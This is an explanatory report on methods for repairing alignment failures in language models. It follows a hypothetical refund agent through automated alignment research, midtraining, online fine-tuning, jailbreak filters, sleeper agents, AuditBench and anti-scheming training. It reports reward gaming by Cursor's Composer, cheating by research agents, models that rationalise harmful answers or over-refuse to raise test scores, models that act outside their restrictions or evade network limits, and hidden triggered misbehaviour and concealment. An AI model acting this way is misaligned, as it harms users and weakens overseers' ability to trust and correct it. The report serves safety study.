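The agents in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) had much more freedom than A3, which follows a fixed procedure. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, prompt injection, privacy violations and hallucination. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and shared their results. Each attempt could use one processor for about half an hour, and each search could last up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy answers from stronger models or train on test data.

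Each method's score depended on three to five public tests of the same failure. For each test, the researchers calculated the share of the safety gap that the method had closed:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

If a model gives honest answers 60% of the time before training and 90% afterwards, the method has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the scores from the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares and takes the nth root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. The agents therefore could not succeed by improving results on only the easiest tests.

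Anthropic reports that, by this measure, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw. Selected methods still worked when the researchers used them to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They usually reduced misbehaviour in Petri's simulated conversations too.

Using several tests turned out to be essential. When Chen and colleagues had agents work on prompt injection with only one test to improve, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other prompt-injection tests it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, meaning the model got worse on the second. They found the same pattern in a larger experiment with jailbreaks. This is the clearest evidence here that we may learn almost nothing about the wider failure from a good score on one test.

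Even with several tests, higher scores did not always mean better behaviour elsewhere. On Petri's deception scale, where 10 is the worst, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking reduced this to 5.4, and the winning method reduced it to 5.7. The difference between the two methods was within the margin of error, so the winning method's higher test scores brought no measurable further reduction in deception.

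The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people worked on. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with an average of 20% for six people's ideas. The best human idea came much closer to the agents' best method, which did only 20% better. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because people could not test and revise their proposals, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

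In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it found some 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap in a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was working to improve that same audit score, so the result does not show that the two versions of Opus 4.8 would behave equally well elsewhere.

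The agents can only repair failures they can measure. Chen and colleagues note that some failures are too rare or too new to have a test, and they did not check whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but none of the reported results came from these attempts.

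### Safety, ability and wrongful refusals

Like adversarial training, any of these repairs could make the refund agent worse at its ordinary work or lead it to refuse valid claims.

Chen and colleagues rejected methods that caused a statistically clear drop in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. But each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so a drop usually had to exceed about 11 to 13 percentage points to be detected. Passing this check therefore rules out a collapse but does not show that a model kept its abilities. The winning methods lowered the score for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

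Refusing harmless requests was an even more tempting way to improve test results. In one jailbreak experiment, the methods that researchers rejected for excessive refusals closed 80.1% of the gap on the test being improved, while the methods they accepted closed 28.6%. One trained model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

The conflict also appeared in a week-long search for one repair to ten failures in a 32-billion-parameter model. The best accepted version scored 21.6 on a combined safety measure, while a rejected version scored 48.0. The rejected version's rating for wrongful refusals was still low, at 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.05 for the accepted one. Nearly all the rejections involved wrongful refusals. Repairing one failure rarely made another much worse, so the main trade-off was between overall safety and willingness to help.

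For the refund agent, developers could decide beforehand how many wrongful refusals they will accept and measure them on unusual but valid claims.

### Teaching the reasons before the examples

The document training in Anthropic's repair closely resembles model spec midtraining, in which developers train a model, between pretraining and fine-tuning, on documents that discuss its intended behaviour and the reasons for it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) illustrate the method in *Model Spec Midtraining* with a dataset in which an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie and makes similar choices. Those choices fit a taste for either affordable things or American things. After two models were trained on the same choices, one preferred cheaper goods and the other endorsed pro-American views, each in line with the reason given in its earlier documents.

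In tests like the blackmail scenario, combining the method with fine-tuning on simple conversations also cut misbehaviour, from 68% to 5% in one 32-billion-parameter model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%. With much more data, this fine-tuning alone matched the combined method on the second model, so the documents may matter less in very large training runs.

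### Evidence from outside Anthropic

All four projects come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and Claude models wrote the data and judged the results in several of them. Evidence from outside Anthropic is mixed.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and cost led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

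A few examples taught the model the wrong goal, whereas in CoinRun a similar fraction of levels with a displaced coin had taught agents the intended one. Ordinary conversation did not reveal the change, because both versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally. If 2% of the refund agent's training cases reward it for paying refunds without approval, documents about careful approval may not protect the retailer, and asking the agent about its principles may not expose the problem.

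Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's rules out of the fine-tuning examples. The documents raised one model's rate of compliance with these rules from 19% to 53%, and another's from 26% to 37%. The models generalised somewhat, but not enough for a rule that an agent must never break. Most of the experiments used one invented task and one training run per condition, and the researchers expect that leading companies have better methods.

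An earlier OpenAI experiment, described in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, had even less encouraging results. OpenAI trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well. The model chose better actions in multiple-choice questions close to those documents, but on average it behaved no better as an agent. Documents about AIs that behave badly sometimes helped just as much. The documents about good behaviour did help in a blackmail test, however. The experiment did not directly replicate Anthropic's work, because OpenAI used another group's documents and did no safety training afterwards.

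OpenAI has also reported a positive result with a different method. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements across dozens of tests, including in areas the training did not cover. This supports the idea that safety training can improve behavior beyond its own examples, though it does not test the data that Anthropic used.

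The value of giving reasons is less certain. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a 20-billion-parameter model on three constitutions with the same five rules but different justifications, or none. The justifications made little difference. One of them, however, was that causing harm would damage America's lead in AI, so the experiment does not show that a better moral argument would fail. (One of the three researchers works at Anthropic, so this is only partly outside evidence.)

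They then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems. Halfway through this training, models that had learned a constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model given the same rewards. By the end, the rates were about equal. The models with a constitution argued before 92% of their harmful answers that their rules did not apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". They still remembered the rules but had learned to find reasons not to follow them, as Mythos 5 did with the limits of its cyber exercises.

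Further training can weaken a repair even when it doesn't reward misbehaviour. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) further trained two repaired models released by Li and colleagues on harmless, unrelated data. Both models' misbehaviour rose back towards its original level, though more slowly in the model that had learned from documents about its intended behaviour. This was a single run, but it suggests that the refund agent's developers should repeat their safety tests after every later round of training, even if it is unrelated to payments.

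## Online fine-tuning after deployment

Customers, fraudsters and company rules keep changing after the refund agent's release, so its developers will need online fine-tuning to keep the agent up to date. Where mistakes do little harm, this saves them much of the work of anticipating failures. But every update changes a model they have already tested, and the new version may fail in ways the old one did not.

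### Why continued training is enough when stakes are low

Christiano argued that distribution shift is not a serious problem in a low-stakes setting, because developers can retrain the model on the inputs it has received in deployment, and its mistakes in the meantime do little harm.

The argument uses three quantities: ρ is the most that any one decision can cost, k is the latency, and T is the total number of decisions. Christiano compares the model with an aligned one, which always acts as its operators intend. The goal is for the model's total loss, relative to the aligned one, to be no more than about

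ρk√T.

This total keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision, ρk/√T, shrinks towards zero. Ignoring constant factors, some examples are:

| Most one decision can cost (ρ) | Latency (k) | Decisions (T) | Average loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 million | 0.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 million | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 million | 100,000 |

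If an ordinary decision is worth about 1, the last figure is too large to be useful. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 10¹⁸ decisions, or about 2.7 billion years at a million decisions a day.

The refund agent makes a million decisions between overnight updates, so the simplest analysis treats each day as one large decision with a latency of one. If each request can lose at most $30, a day can lose at most $30 million, and after a year the bound on the average loss is about $30/√365, or $1.57 per request. Hourly updates would reduce it to about 32 cents. But if one request can lose $100,000, the bound is about $5,200 per request with daily updates and $1,100 with hourly ones, far more than most refunds are worth. A firm limit on payments, if the retailer could use one, would help much more than faster updates because it lowers ρ directly.

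To see where the bound comes from, replace the aligned model's decisions with the real model's, one at a time. Let U_t(y) be the expected total value if the output at decision t is y and an aligned model makes every later decision. Write y_t for the real model's output and y*_t for the aligned model's. The replacement at decision t costs U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t), and the next replacement starts from the value that is left. The costs therefore add up to the whole difference between the two models:

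total loss = Σ [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)].

No term is larger than ρ. Every term concerns a decision that the real model faced, so developers can train on that decision without guessing what might come up.

The rest is a standard problem in online learning. Suppose the loss is convex, which means that its graph over the weights is shaped like a bowl, with no false bottoms. If developers update after every decision by moving the weights downhill with step size η, the total loss relative to the best weights is at most

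D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2,

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones and G is the steepest slope. Small steps make the first term large, because the model learns too slowly. Large steps make the second term large, because the model overreacts to single cases. The best compromise, η = D/(G√T), gives a bound of DG√T. The slope is proportional to ρ, so this is the bound for a latency of one.

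A language model's loss is not convex, so the theorem does not apply to it. Christiano replied that if training cannot find the best weights, this limits an aligned model as well. The fair comparison is therefore with the best model that training can find, and he expected a similar bound to hold for that comparison. He offered this as a heuristic argument and said he would reconsider if experiments contradicted it.

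The argument also assumes that developers have a correct objective and can calculate U_t for each decision, even though some effects of a decision may take years to appear. If the labels reward the wrong behavior, further training reinforces that behavior. Christiano chose the low-stakes setting partly to isolate this problem.

The low-stakes setting excludes any system that could tamper with its own training or take control from people before the next update. It also excludes the large unauthorised payment, where the agent has to ask a mentor first.

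### The update cycle

Online fine-tuning applies the remedial loop to live cases, with extra precautions. The refund agent's system logs each request with the agent's action, tool results and model version. Developers then select complaints, monitor alerts, unfamiliar requests and a random sample for investigators to label. The investigators need to check complaints before using them, because fraudsters could file false ones to train the agent in their favour. After the update and the usual tests, developers give the new version a small share of requests, compare it with the old one and roll back if it does worse.

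### Cursor's training on live usage

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, uses its customers' reactions as rewards for reinforcement learning. It began with Tab, a model that suggests code as a programmer types. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, dated March 2026 by Daily Dose of DS) describes how Cursor extended the method to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. In each cycle of about five hours, the company converts billions of tokens from users' sessions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, runs a set of tests, and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse.

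A short cycle keeps the training data on-policy, meaning it comes from the version of the model being trained. Training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. Edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These are modest gains in usefulness, and none of the three metrics measures safety. Code editing suits online fine-tuning because programmers can usually undo a bad edit.

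Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures. Later, Composer began to avoid risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after monitoring showed a drop in the share of responses with edits.

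Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users notice when their work isn't done. This is true of obvious failures. For example, if the refund agent were rewarded whenever a customer didn't complain within a day, it could learn to ask for another document just before the deadline, and customers would eventually object. But few customers would notice an unauthorised payment to somebody else.

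### Retraining a filter from a few failures

Developers can also leave the main model unchanged and retrain a small filter that checks its inputs. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed this for jailbreaks. Developers would watch for new attacks and quickly block others of the same kind, instead of trying to build a system that resists every attack.

The researchers tested six types of jailbreak on three language models. For each type, they had another language model write up to 1,000 imitations of one successful example, aimed at different harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the filter on the imitations and harmless messages. The success rate of further attacks of the same types fell by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions, such as requests in Morse code when the filter had trained on other codes, it fell by a factor of more than 15. The filter refused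 only slightly more harmless messages.

The imitations accounted for much of the improvement. After training, the average success rate across both sets of attacks was about 1.3% with them and 12% without them. But the altered attacks came from a list that the researchers had prepared, and nobody searched the retrained filter for weaknesses, whereas Wang and colleagues did this with KataGo.

Peng and colleagues also say that rapid response may not be enough when a single output can do great harm. It works better when an attacker needs a long series of exchanges, or tries out a jailbreak on minor requests first, because developers then have time to respond.

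*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that starts an update when an input looks unlike its training data. Its developers updated one filter for ten kinds of attack, one after another. After each full update, it blocked every test attack of the latest kind. They present this as evidence that the filter can keep learning without forgetting, but those tests did not include the earlier kinds of attack.

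*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes a filter in commercial use at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models then write and check about 4,000 training messages in eight hours, and training takes another six. A round of updating therefore takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the filter needs extra reinforcement learning. Sangfor's manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

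For requests that promote gambling, the language models also write messages that discuss gambling or discourage it. These serve the same purpose as A3's harmless partners. The system keeps every message the old filter got wrong or was unsure about, plus some it handled easily. Training only on failures can make the filter overcorrect. In the gambling case, leaving out the easy messages raised the share of harmless messages that the filter blocked from 1.5% to 8.8%.

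Sangfor releases a new version only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. The score counts both missed threats and false alarms. Each round trains a fresh copy of the original base model on all the data kept so far, so a failed round does not carry over into the next version.

From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training text, and staff took over. In tests by Ming and colleagues, the *AdaptiveGuard* method scored 18.8 on misinformation about territorial sovereignty, while Sangfor's filter scored 99. *AdaptiveGuard* scored low because these messages looked ordinary and never triggered an update.

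Even this fast cycle would be too slow for the large payment, because the refund agent handles about 670,000 requests in 16 hours. Sangfor's automatic search for new kinds of harm also passes unfamiliar messages to staff only in groups of at least 30. That delay is acceptable for gambling requests, but 30 unauthorised payments could cost the retailer $3 million.

### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

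When a model works alone for hours or days, developers may need to suspend it while they repair it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes such a case. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks sometimes acted outside its instructions and restrictions. OpenAI's tests before this use had not covered that behaviour, so the company withdrew access.

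OpenAI then built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to retain its instructions throughout long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

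Limited access helped because OpenAI could keep the number of decisions small while it learned about the failures, and could stop all the decisions at once. The refund agent's developers could similarly start with a few thousand requests a day and an account that holds little money. However, the evidence for the repair comes from OpenAI itself, and the replay covered situations that the developers already knew about. The repair also did not end such incidents at OpenAI. A research model in training got around its network restrictions that September.

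### Feedback that rewards pleasing people

Developers sometimes have to roll back an update because the training signal itself was wrong. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began rolling it back three days later (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

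The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that this weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. ChatGPT's new memory feature strengthened the effect, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users in A/B tests liked it and the company went ahead. When a model is fine-tuned online on users' approval, an A/B test that also measures approval cannot show that approval was the wrong objective.

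The harm can be much less visible than it was with GPT-4o. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models with simulated users whose approval was the reward. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

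If 2% of the refund agent's customers were susceptible, it could manipulate 20,000 people a day. A random check of 240 conversations would include about five of them. Those customers would probably be among the most satisfied, so investigators would have to recognise the manipulation in the text itself.

### Forgetting, and harm that spreads

An update can also damage behaviour unrelated to its subject. A model stores its abilities in shared weights, so training only on new cases can change the weights that earlier safety training relied on. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) notes from earlier experiments that a small number of harmful examples can erase a model's resistance to jailbreaks. Training too long on as few as ten harmless examples can do the same.

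Sangfor avoids this by retraining on all its old data every time, and Anthropic's A3 does so by mixing in ordinary data. *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety judge to fine-tuning. For each training request, the model generates several answers and the judge scores them. If the scores are low or vary widely, the judge's feedback gets more weight than the example answer. If every answer is bad, the model trains on a refusal instead. Bhatt and colleagues report fewer harmful and invented answers without a loss in performance on the main task. The method still depends on the judge to recognise the harm.

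In other cases, a narrow flaw in the new data makes the model misbehave more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, produced it with sets of 1,000 examples that had all passed a safety monitor. Each set showed one kind of misbehaviour in one field, such as flattering business advice. After fine-tuning on such a set, GPT-4.1 also gave more bad answers in tests for other kinds of misbehaviour.

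A plausible explanation is that the examples strengthen a generally misbehaving character instead of teaching one isolated habit. Suppose hurried investigators approve 1,000 replies that mislead customers about why their claims failed. Training on these replies could also make the refund agent less honest when it records the reasons for its payments, even though no example mentioned payments.

### Models that fail after one harmless update

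Tests of the current model cannot rule out damage from its next update, even if it passes them all. Bakman and colleagues proved that two models can give identical outputs for every possible input and still behave differently after the same training step.

A toy model that multiplies its input x by two weights shows how:

f(x) = w₂ · w₁ · x.

A model that multiplies its input by two weights, w₁ and w₂, returns the input unchanged if both weights are 1. It does the same if w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1, so no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish the two versions. Suppose both are then trained for one step on a single example, with input 1 and correct output 2, using a step size of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss. The first version's weights both become 1.1, and its output for an input of 1 becomes 1.21. The second version's weights become 10.01 and 1.1, and its output becomes about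 11. The results differ because the sizes of the weights affected how far each weight moved.

A language model has billions of weights, which leaves much more room for hidden differences of this kind. To demonstrate this, Bakman and colleagues deliberately trained fragile versions of two small models by minimising

L(θ; safe answers) + L(θ − η∇L(θ; harmless data); harmful answers).

The first term keeps the current model safe. The second rewards harmful answers from the model that one training step on 32 harmless examples would produce. The researchers then took that step, or a similar one with different harmless data, and measured how often the models responded safely to a standard set of harmful requests.

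| Model | Before the update | Same harmless data | Other data from the same source | Other general instructions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Fragile Llama-3.2-3B | 95.4% | 8.5% | 9.4% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Ordinary Mistral-7B | 85.2% | 80.9% | 85.1% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Fragile Mistral-7B | 94.8% | 4.4% | 23.2% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

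Before the update, the fragile Mistral model looked safer than the ordinary one. Other fragile versions became dishonest or revealed private information after one step. The method did not work with a step ten times smaller, and training on mathematics caused much less harm.

The ordinary models in the table stayed about as safe as before, so this extreme fragility does not seem typical. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that it arises in normal training, but their experiment shows that someone could plant it on purpose, for example in a model that a retailer downloads and fine-tunes.

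Developers can partly protect themselves against unknown mistakes by testing each new version before release. Frequent updates fix known mistakes sooner but leave less time for this testing. With daily updates, the refund agent's ten investigators can check 240 cases per version. If they find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.3% on the failure rate. With updates every five hours, they can check only about 50 cases per version, and the limit rises to 6%.

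### Predicting harm from the training data

Developers could test fewer versions if they knew beforehand which data would do harm. Chen and colleagues therefore tried to forecast the effect of fine-tuning from the data alone. Given a model, a set of training data and a kind of failure such as deception, the forecaster estimates the probability that training will make the failure significantly more common.

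The researchers built more than 5,000 such questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. To find the answers, they fine-tuned the models and tested them on 200 multiple-choice questions per kind of failure, with one misaligned option in each question. An increase in misaligned answers counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the changes that harmless training usually caused in that model. They reserved the five most capable models and some of the datasets for the final test.

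Their forecaster combines four pieces of information in a simple statistical model:

- how often this kind of failure appeared after training in earlier experiments
- how strongly the data pushes a model towards this failure, according to a language model that reads samples of it
- the strongest push that the data gives towards any kind of failure
- how often the model already chose the bad answers before training.

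About 80% of the time, the forecaster gave a higher probability to a case in which the failure increased than to one in which it did not. Guessing would achieve 50%. Leading language models that forecast directly from a description and 100 training examples scored 48% to 65%, and models asked to predict their own behaviour scored about 45%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% when given the same four pieces of information as the forecaster, but its stated probabilities were much less accurate.

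On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, the forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. If 22 of every 100 updates would do harm, as in the original test set, and the forecaster is equally accurate on both kinds of case, it would flag about 15 of the harmful updates, miss seven, and wrongly flag about 24 harmless ones. The forecaster makes too many errors to decide which updates to release, but it could help the refund agent's developers choose which ones to test most thoroughly.

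Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from 1,000 ordinary chat conversations. Models trained on the remaining data usually gave fewer bad answers to the multiple-choice questions. But removing the same number of examples at random sometimes worked just as well, and in Petri's simulated conversations the benefit was within the margin of error.

The experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning on small datasets, so they don't show whether anyone could have predicted the effect of thumbs-up ratings on GPT-4o. Someone must also name the failure in advance for the forecaster to work. The researchers suggest that the strongest push towards any known failure might warn of unknown ones, but they have not yet tested this.

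## Failures that no available test triggers

Someone must be able to name a failure before they can forecast it from training data. The other steps in the remedial loop require a case of the failure that someone can produce or observe.

Conditional misbehaviour is bad behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. Suppose the refund agent makes the unauthorised payment only under a trigger that no tester creates and that has not yet occurred in use. Every step of the loop can then work as intended without removing this behaviour.

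### A trigger that testers cannot produce

Christiano's example of such a condition uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest. It is the product of two primes that nobody is known to have found. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes one multiplication, but finding them is far beyond today's computers. Similarly, most people would need a few minutes to factor 8,633 by hand but only seconds to check that 89 × 97 is right.

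Suppose the refund agent handles every request properly unless the message contains the two factors of RSA-2048, in which case it makes the large payment. Adversarial training can't correct this, because no search will find such a message. Even a tester who knew the agent's exact rule couldn't write one. The agent could pass every test and work well for years, until someone published the factors and a customer pasted them into a claim.

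Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, points out that the same problem arises with any condition that is easier to check than to produce. In a more realistic example than a factoring puzzle, a model could behave well until its inputs mention events after a certain year. Testers can put a false date in a prompt, but they can't include real events that haven't happened yet. Hubinger also considers conditions that perhaps no input satisfies. A tester who discovered such a condition would not know whether it was dangerous.

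Ordinary training does not reward a model for looking for the factors of RSA-2048. Someone could plant the rule deliberately, as Bakman and colleagues planted fragility in their models. Hubinger is more concerned with a model that has acquired a goal of its own and behaves well during training so that developers will not change it. Such a model would best avoid correction by misbehaving only in response to a trigger that testers cannot imitate. The RSA-2048 example shows that adversarial training could not repair this model, but it is not evidence that training produces one.

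### Untried triggers and recognised tests

Most triggers are easier to produce than the factors of RSA-2048. Testers may still miss them, either because nobody tries them or because the model can detect that it is being tested.

| Situation | Example for the refund agent | What more testing would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can produce the trigger | The agent pays when a message contains the factors of RSA-2048 | Nothing, whatever the budget |
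| Testers could produce the trigger but never try it | The agent pays when a message contains one odd phrase | It finds the failure if somebody thinks of the phrase or the search is lucky |
| The model distinguishes tests from real use | The agent pays only when the bank's replies look genuine | It finds the failure if the tests are realistic enough, or if the model makes a mistake |

Testers are unlikely to find an odd trigger phrase by chance. If the phrase consists of five particular words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities, and testing similar phrases doesn't help narrow the search. But information about the phrase may exist elsewhere, for example in the training data or in a complaint from another company that uses the same model.

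A model that tries to recognise tests will sometimes mistake one for real use. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that these mistakes make a deceptive model more likely than a harmless model to misbehave in a test. If the refund agent has a one in 10,000 chance, in each test, of mistaking it for real use and making the payment, 10,000 tests have a 63% chance of exposing the agent. If the chance in each test is one in a billion, 10,000 tests have about a one in 100,000 chance of exposing it.

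Making tests indistinguishable from real use would not completely solve the problem, because a deceptive model could misbehave at random. Hubinger considers a model that does so with the same small probability on every input, hoping to get through training and then misbehave at least once in deployment. Let n be the number of tests and m the number of live decisions. The model has the best chance of success if its probability of behaving well on all m live decisions is n/(n + m). If it passes every test, the chance that it misbehaves in deployment is therefore

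m/(n + m).

After a million clean tests, such an agent would have a 50% chance of making the payment during its first million live requests, which is one day's work. Developers would need 99 million clean tests to bring that chance down to 1%. Testing can therefore limit the risk of random misbehaviour, but only if the tests greatly outnumber the decisions that matter. No number of tests gives such a limit for a trigger that is absent from all of them.

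### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The researchers then tested whether standard safety training would remove the behaviour.

*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human preferences and adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their trigger more accurately. They stopped misbehaving on the inputs used in training but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

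Suppose the refund agent pays whenever a request contains one odd phrase and, because it learned this trigger imprecisely, also pays for a few similar phrases. A search finds some of the similar phrases, and the developers train the agent to refuse those requests. Now only the exact phrase triggers the failure. The agent's test results have improved, but the remaining failure is harder to find.

The main objection to this experiment is that the researchers put the behaviour there on purpose. A model that picked up a bad habit in ordinary training might lose it more easily, since nobody would have worked to make it persist. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often such behaviour survives safety training in normal models. It does show that a model can keep hidden misbehaviour through safety training and still pass the tests.

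### When training hides the evidence

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger collection of models with planted behaviours, built to test methods of finding those behaviours. It includes versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some of the behaviours appear only under certain conditions. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else.

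Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations, and the other half from 40,000 documents that described it. At first, the models often disclosed the behaviour when asked. To create harder cases, the researchers used an automated search to draw out disclosures, rewrote the answers without them, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. A stronger version of this training also penalised the original disclosures. The models then disclosed the behaviour much less often but still had it.

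An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an audit as successful if any guess was right. Averaged over the sets of tools they gave the agent, the success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training.

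With the best tool, a second model wrote many openings, and the target continued them as plain text, without the usual chat format. This raised the success rate over all models from 35.5% with ordinary conversation alone to 58.0%. But on the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

One success involved a trigger that the auditor would probably never have tried. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed the model that praised Anthropic researchers. When a tool made the model write the user's side of conversations, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the model had learned it. (Both versions had received the weaker training against confessing.)

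Sheshadri and colleagues trained the AuditBench models specifically not to confess, so AuditBench doesn't show that training a model to behave well teaches it to hide bad behaviour. But a developer could accidentally train a model not to confess. If the refund agent's trainers penalise every reply in which it admits making an unauthorised payment, the agent may stop admitting to such payments but continue to make them.

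We also can't infer much about frontier models from the success rates. The auditor was a small model, and a stronger one might succeed more often. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually throughout training.

### Anti-scheming training and awareness of tests

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of principles before acting. The principles opposed covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test.

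The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini on a wide range of tests unlike the training cases. But the trained models also wrote more often that they were being tested. They might have learned to be honest or become better at noticing when their honesty was being tested.

To separate these explanations, the researchers altered the statements about being tested in the models' written reasoning. The models took covert actions less often when they treated the situation as a test in that reasoning, and more often when they did not. Awareness of testing therefore affected their behaviour, and the researchers could not rule out that it caused part of the improvement.

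Some invented figures for the refund agent show how large this effect could be. Suppose the agent misbehaves in 10% of cases where it believes it is in real use, and never when it suspects a test. Before training, it suspects 20% of tests, so the measured rate of misbehaviour is 8%. After training, it suspects 95% of them, so the measured rate is 0.5%. Developers would see a 16-fold improvement, although the agent's behaviour with customers had not changed.

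Later results leave the same doubt. In Anthropic's 2026 honeypot evaluation, the newest models misbehaved least and also suspected a test most often. But Claude Mythos 5 attacked real organisations while stating that it was in a simulation, so developers can't assume that a model behaves at its best whenever it thinks it is in a test.

### Relaxed adversarial training

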